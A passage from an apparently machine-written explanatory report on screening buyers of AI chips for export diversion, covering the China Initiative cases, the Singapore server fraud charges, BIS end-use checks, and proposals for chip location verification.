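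Sellers may also start treating a person's origin as a sign of diversion. The rules on AI chips depend on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but a researcher's Chinese name or birthplace is very poor evidence of diversion. Suppose that 1 in 500 laboratories is a front, and that 60 per cent of fronts and 20 per cent of real laboratories have a Chinese-born researcher on the order. Only 0.6 per cent of the laboratories with such a researcher would then be fronts.

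The Justice Department's China Initiative, begun in 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage, shows the risk of giving too much weight to Chinese connections. Prosecutors charged about two dozen academics, many for allegedly hiding links with Chinese institutions, and several of the best-known cases collapsed.

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to stand trial under the China Initiative. The FBI watched him and his family for nearly two years, according to Axios' *Chinese researcher accused of spying under China Initiative acquitted of charges* (2021). Agents told his superiors that he had ties to the Chinese military, but could not confirm that he was a spy. Prosecutors instead charged him with fraud over part-time work in China. The first trial ended without a verdict, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021, after he had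 lost his job. He got back into his office in February 2022, according to The China Project's *The China Initiative is dead, but its repercussions live on* (2022).

In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, because new information meant the government could "no longer meet its burden of proof at trial". The next day they agreed to drop 58 of 59 counts against Simon Ang of the University of Arkansas, who pleaded guilty to one count of making a false statement to the FBI. Arnold & Porter's *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases* (2022) describes both outcomes. Han reports that an appeal court threw out the last of four convictions against Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas in July 2024, 1,786 days after his arrest in 2019. Tao had lost his post and run up $2.3 million in legal fees, according to NextShark's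 *Kansas researcher says he 'lost almost everything' to Trump-era China probe*.

These cases were mostly disputes about disclosure, and they don't show how many of the accused academics were innocent. But the investigators, like a screener, inferred a hidden purpose from a connection, and connections with China were common among researchers who had done nothing wrong. The investigators also had search powers and years to investigate, so a salesperson who makes the same inference in an afternoon is less likely to discover the mistake, and the laboratory may never learn why its order failed.

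The effects spread beyond the people charged. The South China Morning Post's *Axed China Initiative's racial profiling legacy haunts scientists in US* describes a survey in which 42 per cent of Chinese scientists felt racially profiled by the US government, against 4.7 per cent of non-Asian scientists. Those who felt profiled were more likely to consider leaving the country. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared researchers in China who had worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans, and estimated that the initiative cut the first group's yearly citations by 6 per cent, which some supporters of the policy might consider a success.

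The Justice Department retired the China Initiative's name in February 2022, conceding that it had "fueled a narrative of intolerance and bias". *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026) reports that a House committee voted 34 to 28 in September 2025 for a spending bill whose accompanying report told the department to restore the programme's policies. Congress dropped the instruction in January 2026, after more than 1,000 academics signed a letter against it. Chen, quoted in the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026), called the removal "an important step" but said "it is not the end".

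### Why a seller might still refuse

The collapsed cases do not rule out diversion. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), published by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that China runs an "elaborate espionage ecosystem" that includes technology transfer disguised as collaboration, and that the United States has done too little to disrupt it. On this view, a seller should accept many false alarms, because one missed front could help design a weapon, while a laboratory that loses an order can usually buy elsewhere.

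The arithmetic makes this argument stronger than it may seem. Refusing every customer with a thin web presence turns away 94 real laboratories for each front it stops, but this is still better than supplying them all if a missed front does more than 94 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. For customers who also cannot confirm their power supply, the harm need only be just over four times as great. Someone who puts the harm of a lost order at $100,000 and that of a diversion at $10 million would refuse both groups.

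Sellers also have money at stake. Besides Cadence's penalty, Bureau of Industry and Security reports a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for sending chip-making equipment to a listed company, and the indictment over $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers. These figures are a poor guide to the cost of missing a small front, though, because the cases involved far more money than an institute's order for two servers, and some of Cadence's staff knew who the customer was.

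The harm also depends on the size of the order. Chinese universities have bought H200s in pairs from local dealers, so a front that obtains sixteen may add little to what its backers could get anyway. A thousand servers would matter much more, as would sixty small orders all sent to the same place.

Besides supplying or refusing, the seller can ask for more evidence. Suppose the screener asks the 56 customers with both signs for a hosting contract and a reference from a former employer, and 95 per cent of the laboratories but only 20 per cent of the fronts can provide them. About 43 laboratories and two fronts would pass, while about two laboratories and nine fronts would fail. The screener would then wrongly refuse about two laboratories, instead of the 45 it would wrongly refuse by rejecting all 56 customers. The checks would take perhaps a week or two of work.

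### What a small laboratory can offer

A laboratory that expects to look suspicious can prepare its answers before it orders hardware. It can't change how recently it was founded, but it can supply facts that a third party will confirm.

The most useful document may be a list of the people who will use the machines, with each person's employer and the location of that employer's headquarters. BIS recommends a signed certificate naming the parties to the sale, but a list of users also gives the seller people to contact. The list should include visitors and outside collaborators who will have accounts, though the seller does not need to ask for anyone's birthplace.

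A signed hosting contract resolves doubts about power supply, particularly if the laboratory lets the data centre confirm it. A laboratory that hasn't chosen a site can offer a written quotation and accept a later shipping date. Sharing an address with a listed company would otherwise look damning, but the laboratory may be able to resolve the concern with a lease for, say, room 304 and a letter from the building's manager saying that the listed company in room 512 is a separate tenant.

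Two references are usually enough if the referees knew the researchers before the order. A former head of department and a grant officer would be suitable. The laboratory should tell them to expect a call, since a professor may refuse to talk to an unknown chip seller, and the seller could take the refusal as a failed check. The seller should still look up the referees' telephone numbers itself.

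Staged delivery limits the seller's loss if it has misjudged the buyer. The Lisbon institute, for example, could take one of its four servers first and the other three after an engineer has seen the first one running. A front would get eight chips instead of 32, unless it set up the first server properly and waited. A real institute would lose some time but learn whether its cooling works before paying for everything. This arrangement suits a group that runs many small experiments, but it is much less useful to one that needs all 32 chips to train a single model. That group might prefer an audit.

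BIS suggests that sellers visit the data centre or send an independent certified auditor. A $5,000 visit would add less than half a per cent to the cost of an order worth more than $1 million. It would be out of proportion for a single second-hand server, and a seller who insists on a visit in that case should pay for it or send its own engineer instead. The laboratory can offer a repeat audit at a later date, which a front that plans to move the machines has good reason to avoid.

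None of this helps a laboratory if the seller sends only a form letter declining its order. The seller can tell the laboratory which fact is missing, such as the installation address or the funder's name, without explaining how it weighs the signs. A real laboratory can often supply that fact the same day.

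## Deciding, and verifying after delivery

BIS's general guidance to exporters, "Know Your Customer", allows a seller to proceed if the buyer's answers explain the red flag. If the seller is still concerned, it should either drop the sale or give BIS all the relevant facts, normally in a licence application.

### From doubt to decision

In practice a seller has five choices, and may need more than one of them for the same order.

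| Decision | When it fits | What the seller does next |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | A fact is missing, and a real laboratory could supply it | Names the fact and sets a date for the answer |
| Hold | The answer depends on something still to come, such as a hosting contract | Keeps the goods, and keeps any deposit refundable |
| Refuse | The buyer will not answer, or an outside check contradicts the answer | Declines without accusing anybody, and tells its other sales offices |
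| Seek a licence | The rules require one, or the seller finds the explanation plausible but cannot confirm it | Sends BIS its doubts along with the order |
| Report | Somebody forged a document or borrowed an institute's name, or delivered goods have disappeared | Preserves the evidence, takes legal advice and contacts BIS's enforcement office |

The seller needs a licence to supply the chemists in Kuala Lumpur, however convincing they are. It still has to do its own checks first, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on the facts in the application. If the seller knows that the university's switchboard staff have never heard of the institute's director and leaves this out, the licence will give it little protection. The Lisbon institute needs no licence, so the seller can decide that case itself. It can also ask for advice, as exporters routinely do. The BIS *FY 2025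 Annual Report* counts 35,516 telephone and e-mail enquiries from exporters in a year.

An explanation clears a red flag if it accounts for the odd fact and somebody independent of the buyer confirms it. If a laboratory says it gave a parcel shop's address because it has no loading dock, the building's manager can confirm that by phone, and the data centre can confirm in writing where the servers are going next. Another letter from the laboratory's director would not be independent confirmation. A seller who finds a match on the Entity List needs a licence, whatever the buyer's explanation.

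Someone who earns no commission on the sale should decide whether it goes ahead. At Cadence, the account executive who knew the most about the Central South CAD Center also had the most to lose by speaking up.

US rules require exporters to keep their records for five years. A useful note is short and specific: "Institute founded in 2024. Founder's former head of department confirmed the group and its work by telephone on 3 December; number taken from the university's own site. Flag cleared by R. Costa." Such a note spares a real laboratory from answering the same questions with every order. A seller should keep notes on refusals too. The group in the Zheng case allegedly came back within months in the name of a second Thai company, and a salesperson with no record of the first attempt would have had to start the checks again.

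American law generally lets sellers decide whether to report a suspicious buyer. The reason to report is that officials may be able to see the buyer's orders from other sellers, which no seller can. But a report can also lead to an investigation of a small, honest laboratory, so it should include only facts, such as a forged lease, and not impressions.

The seller also may not repair, update or help transfer equipment that it knows was exported illegally without BIS authorisation. Cadence broke this rule when it transferred its software to Phytium.

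### What an end-user statement is worth

In a signed end-user statement, the buyer names who will use the goods, where and for what. BIS suggests that the buyer also specify whether it will use the chips itself, keep them in stock, resell them to a named customer or rent out computing power. The buyer certifies that it will not pass the chips on for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and promises to obey US export rules and require anyone it supplies to do the same. The signatory gives a title, phone number and email address.

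On 27 February 2025 Singapore charged three men, Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Li Ming, with fraud over what they allegedly told server makers about end users. The charges against Wei and Woon concerned a promise that certain items would go only to the authorised consignee, according to The Sun Malaysia. Two weeks later prosecutors told a court that the case involved $390 million of transactions and that Singapore firms had supplied the servers to Malaysia (Reuters, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*, 2025).

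The case has grown since then. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) names Jenny Lim, chief financial officer of Aperia International, and reports that 22 people and companies are under investigation. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) gives the fullest account of the allegations. Between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Lim allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that one of three Aperia companies would be the end user of the servers. Li allegedly told Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would hold the servers and lease them out, and that he was its employee, but the police say he controlled it. They have also barred the disposal of a bungalow worth about S$55 million, which they say Wei bought partly with the proceeds.

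No court has reached a verdict. The first four defendants had not entered pleas by July 2026, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026). On 13 November, prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) links the charges to 917 servers and describes them as charges of consenting to fraud, while CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes them as charges of consenting to money laundering by two companies.

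The main charges are for deceiving the suppliers, so prosecutors have to show that the statements were dishonest, but not where the servers ended up. Signed statements therefore have some deterrent value. Someone who signs a false one in Singapore risks up to 20 years in prison on each fraud charge, even if the chips have disappeared. The threat is much weaker if the signatory lives where no prosecutor will pursue the case.

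A statement does little to stop somebody who is prepared to lie. The head of Sharif University signed one, and so did Phytium. According to messages that Gerut quotes from the Zheng case, Kelly remarked that another company had a convincing website, pitch decks and financial records, and English allegedly replied that he had faked his own weeks earlier. The statement is more useful if the seller checks it line by line. Li's alleged claim about leasing, for instance, should prompt a supplier to ask for the names of the companies that would lease the servers.

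### Official visits

BIS can send an officer to carry out two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-licence check, the officer visits the buyer before BIS decides on the application and can see whether the institute has an office, staff and a suitable server room. This visit would have found New Matrix's empty unit. In a post-shipment verification, the officer goes to see the goods after delivery.

BIS does not do many of these checks. According to the findings of a House bill on congress.wiki, its officers carried out over 1,400 in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, when BIS was handling about 45,000 licence applications a year. Axios (2025) reported 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, with a plan to increase the number to 30. If 12 officers did all of those checks, each did about 117 a year, or roughly one every two working days. The checks covered every kind of controlled goods.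 Congress has since given BIS another $44 million, and the bureau has asked for 40 more officers abroad in fiscal year 2027.

More officers will help only if BIS follows up what they find. The Commerce Department's inspector general audited the Russia controls and found that BIS had not documented its process for end-use checks and had no detailed procedures for them (Commerce OIG, 2026). Staff did not always open an investigative lead after an unfavourable check, or complete enforcement action after a check they could not verify.

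The officers also need the host government's consent. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits and can delay them. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can begin putting the buyer on the Unverified List, even if the buyer did nothing to cause the delay. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the buyer to the Entity List.

### Getting on and off the Unverified List

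An organisation can end up on the Unverified List because an officer could not find it, because it could not produce the goods, or because nobody arranged the visit. The listing is not a finding of wrongdoing. In one round, BIS added 18 organisations to the list and removed five, according to Export Compliance Daily. Deliberate evasion is more serious, and it was among BIS's grounds for adding 32 organisations to the Entity List in September 2025, Export Compliance Daily also reports.

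A seller can still supply an organisation on the Unverified List but cannot use licence exceptions to do so. For goods that need no licence, the buyer must first sign a statement that includes a promise to cooperate with checks. Being listed would matter a good deal to the Lisbon institute, which can otherwise buy H200s freely, but less to the chemists in Kuala Lumpur, whose servers need a licence anyway.

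An organisation leaves the list when BIS can verify it, usually after a successful visit. In February 2022, after the pandemic had held up visits, BIS listed the Wuxi and Shanghai sites of WuXi Biologics, a Chinese contract drug research and manufacturing company. The company's shares fell by more than a fifth in a day. It explained that it imported bioreactor controllers and a type of filter. BIS removed the Wuxi site in October and the Shanghai site in December, so a business with real laboratories and an ordinary explanation had at least one site on the list for ten months. The House bill's findings warn that inconclusive checks can lead BIS to list people wrongly.

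### Pressure to approve

The other official safeguard is the licence review, which depends on having enough staff and letting them object. GAO reported in June 2025 that BIS's funded positions had grown from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024. GAO recommended that Commerce give the other reviewing agencies all the relevant information and consult them before changing licence conditions, and Commerce agreed.

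The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published in November 2026, is the source of the reports about hurried H200 licences and describes something quite different. It names Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, as the official who pressed staff, and cites three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said he had overridden other departments' objections. Stanciuc had not independently verified the account and includes no reply from Kessler or BIS.

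In July, before the story appeared, Kessler told a House committee that "licenses were being rubber-stamped" at the bureau before the Trump administration, even for organisations on the Entity List (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). Former Commerce officials allege that the present leadership failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*.

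A fast approval can still be a careful one, and speed helps real laboratories. But if the account is right, some licences were issued even though officials with relevant knowledge had objected, and a seller could not tell which ones. A seller should therefore keep its own file on the buyer even when it has a licence.

### Looking at the machines

Everything so far concerns promises and predictions, but after delivery the seller can check whether the servers are where they should be. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compare methods that governments or companies could introduce within about a year. The ratings below are their judgements, not test results.

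| Method | Effectiveness | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through shipping papers | Low | Staff time | Forged papers |
| Live video tour directed by the inspector | Medium | Some time on each side | AI-generated video |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Installation and a secure connection | AI-generated video |
| Visit | High | Travel and skilled staff | Too expensive to repeat often |
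| Returning a chosen chip at short notice | High | A national register, and secure storage at embassies | Nobody does it yet |
| Measuring how fast a chip replies | High | Under $1 million for software; $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers | Works only on chips that are running and connected |

An inspector at a large site can check a random sample of chips instead of all of them. If 50 of 1,000 chips are missing, an inspector who picks 58 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only ten are missing, the inspector needs to pick about 260 for the same chance. The Lisbon institute has 32 chips in four servers, so it would be simpler to check them all.

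Sampling works only if the inspector has a list of what should be there. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. A seller can keep its own list by recording the serial numbers at dispatch and requiring the laboratory, in the contract, to report any repair or move.

The inspector must also confirm that the machines are genuine. In the Super Micro prosecution, prosecutors allege in the indictment that inspectors saw substitute machines because the real ones had already gone to China. Gerut reported in May 2026 that the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, had pleaded not guilty, and that prosecutors had not charged the company. If the allegation is true, a visit deserves its "high" rating only when the inspector tests the equipment. Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming the identity of the inspector's guides and checking that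 the servers work. A stronger test is to verify a running chip's identity using its built-in cryptographic key, which cannot be imitated with a label.

BIS recommends third-party auditors but has no accreditation scheme for them, so the seller has to judge their competence. An auditor who hopes for more work from the laboratory also has a reason to be lenient. The seller should choose the auditor and receive the report directly, even if the laboratory pays.

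A video tour is probably the best first check for a small laboratory. A staff member carries a camera through the server room and follows instructions that nobody could have prepared for, such as holding up a code the inspector has just supplied or opening the third server from the bottom. Real-time video fakes are improving, so a tour is weaker evidence than a visit, but it takes an hour and a laboratory can do it twice a year.

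Short-notice returns would be more demanding, giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Avellar and Grunewald think the burden would be small because data centres already swap faulty chips, and they cite a computing centre that replaced about nine in every 2,000 each year. But that centre had more than 1,000 chips and its own technicians. A group with one server would have to stop work and find someone who could remove a $30,000 processor. BIS could lend a replacement, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, but would still have to deliver it in time.

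All these methods test what the buyer has declared. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared facilities in Iraq and missed a secret weapons programme. Avellar and Grunewald use this example to argue for combining inspections with other information. Similarly, a laboratory may show its four servers to every visitor while servers bought in its name from another seller go elsewhere.

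### Chips that report where they are

The cheapest way to check the location of many chips is to time their replies. A trusted server at a known place sends each chip a random number, the chip signs it with its built-in key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres from the server for each millisecond of round-trip delay.

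A server in Singapore is about 300 kilometres from the laboratory in Kuala Lumpur. If the chip replies to the server in 8 milliseconds, it must be within 800 kilometres of Singapore. A chip in Hainan, the southernmost Chinese province, would be about 2,000 kilometres away and would need at least 20 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network can delay a chip that is still in the laboratory.

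Researchers have tried a basic version of location verification on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The software is optional for customers and will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Rajaraman and colleagues object that an operator who installs it can also disable or remove it, which makes it much less useful for detecting a front than for helping a laboratory prove its honesty. If a chip doesn't report, that would be a reason to ask the operator why, though a hospital may have good reasons to keep its servers off the internet.

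A diverter with a fast private line can also make a distant chip seem close by using any extra milliseconds the checker allows for congestion. Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a 5G radio in the chip's package to make the timing more regular. In their simulations, this system rejected every reply relayed over 300 kilometres of fibre, while an ordinary 5G connection needed a relay distance of 2,000 kilometres to do the same. The radio would require new hardware, so it cannot help with servers already in use.

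### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make some kind of verification compulsory. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Congressional leaders then agreed to add it to the annual defence bill with two other measures on chip exports. Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). By 8 December the House text included all three measures. They were not yet law, but Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days, according to a summary of its report in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

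The version the committee passed gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Location signals are only one option, although people often describe it as a tracking law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections and company attestations as alternatives. An attestation would add little to the end-user statements sellers already collect.

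*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the bill for calling for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it. The Commerce Department could add this requirement when it writes the detailed rules. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise.

### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Nvidia's work on location software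 makes Foster's account easier to believe, at least for the newest chips.

Cost is a weak objection to timing replies. Even the highest estimate for the servers, $12.5 million a year, is about the price of 400 H200s. Cost is a stronger objection to inspections, because requiring one for every small buyer would cost some of them more than the doubts about them justify.

Laboratories may reasonably worry about privacy. A location check needs only a random number, a signature and a time, and reveals nothing about the patients or molecules in the laboratory's data. Software that also reports how busy each chip is reveals more, as does an outside visitor with a camera. A laboratory can ask that the check cover only location and serial numbers, and that screens be turned off while it is done.

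The security objection is stronger. Nvidia has argued publicly that a built-in "kill switch" for disabling a chip remotely would give hackers and hostile governments a target. A location check doesn't need a kill switch, but some proposals include one. In the design by Rajaraman and colleagues, a chip stops computing when its permission expires and starts again after it passes another check. A chip that hasn't been diverted would still fail about one check in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a cluster of 256 such chips would have at least one failure in about 23 per cent of rounds, and one stopped chip can hold up a whole training run. Permissions that lasted for several rounds would mostly solve this, but they would also let a diverted chip run for longer.

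Foreign governments have their own objections. Beijing denounced the plan to add the chip bills to the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A buyer in a friendly country may also dislike owning a machine that responds to checks from an American company. Sellers could make the check more attractive by accepting it in place of repeated visits.

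### Where a chip is and who uses it

Location checks cannot detect remote use, because the chips stay where they are. Suppose the laboratory in Kuala Lumpur keeps its sixteen H200s where it promised but rents remote access to them every night to a company in Shenzhen. The chips still respond from the right city, the serial numbers match, and a visitor finds two working servers.

Finding out who is using the machines requires looking at accounts and workloads. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of cloud companies that would calculate the total computing each customer received by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed in use and the time. They would limit these audits to large customers because the records are sensitive. A small laboratory could add the hours used each month to its list of organisations with accounts, without giving details of the work.

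The laboratory compiles those figures itself, so the seller needs something to compare them with. Electricity records can help, because servers draw much less power when idle and commercial data centres often meter each customer's use. If the laboratory reports that nobody works at night but the meter shows the full 20 kilowatts at three in the morning, the seller should ask what was running. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a long simulation that a chemist started before going home.
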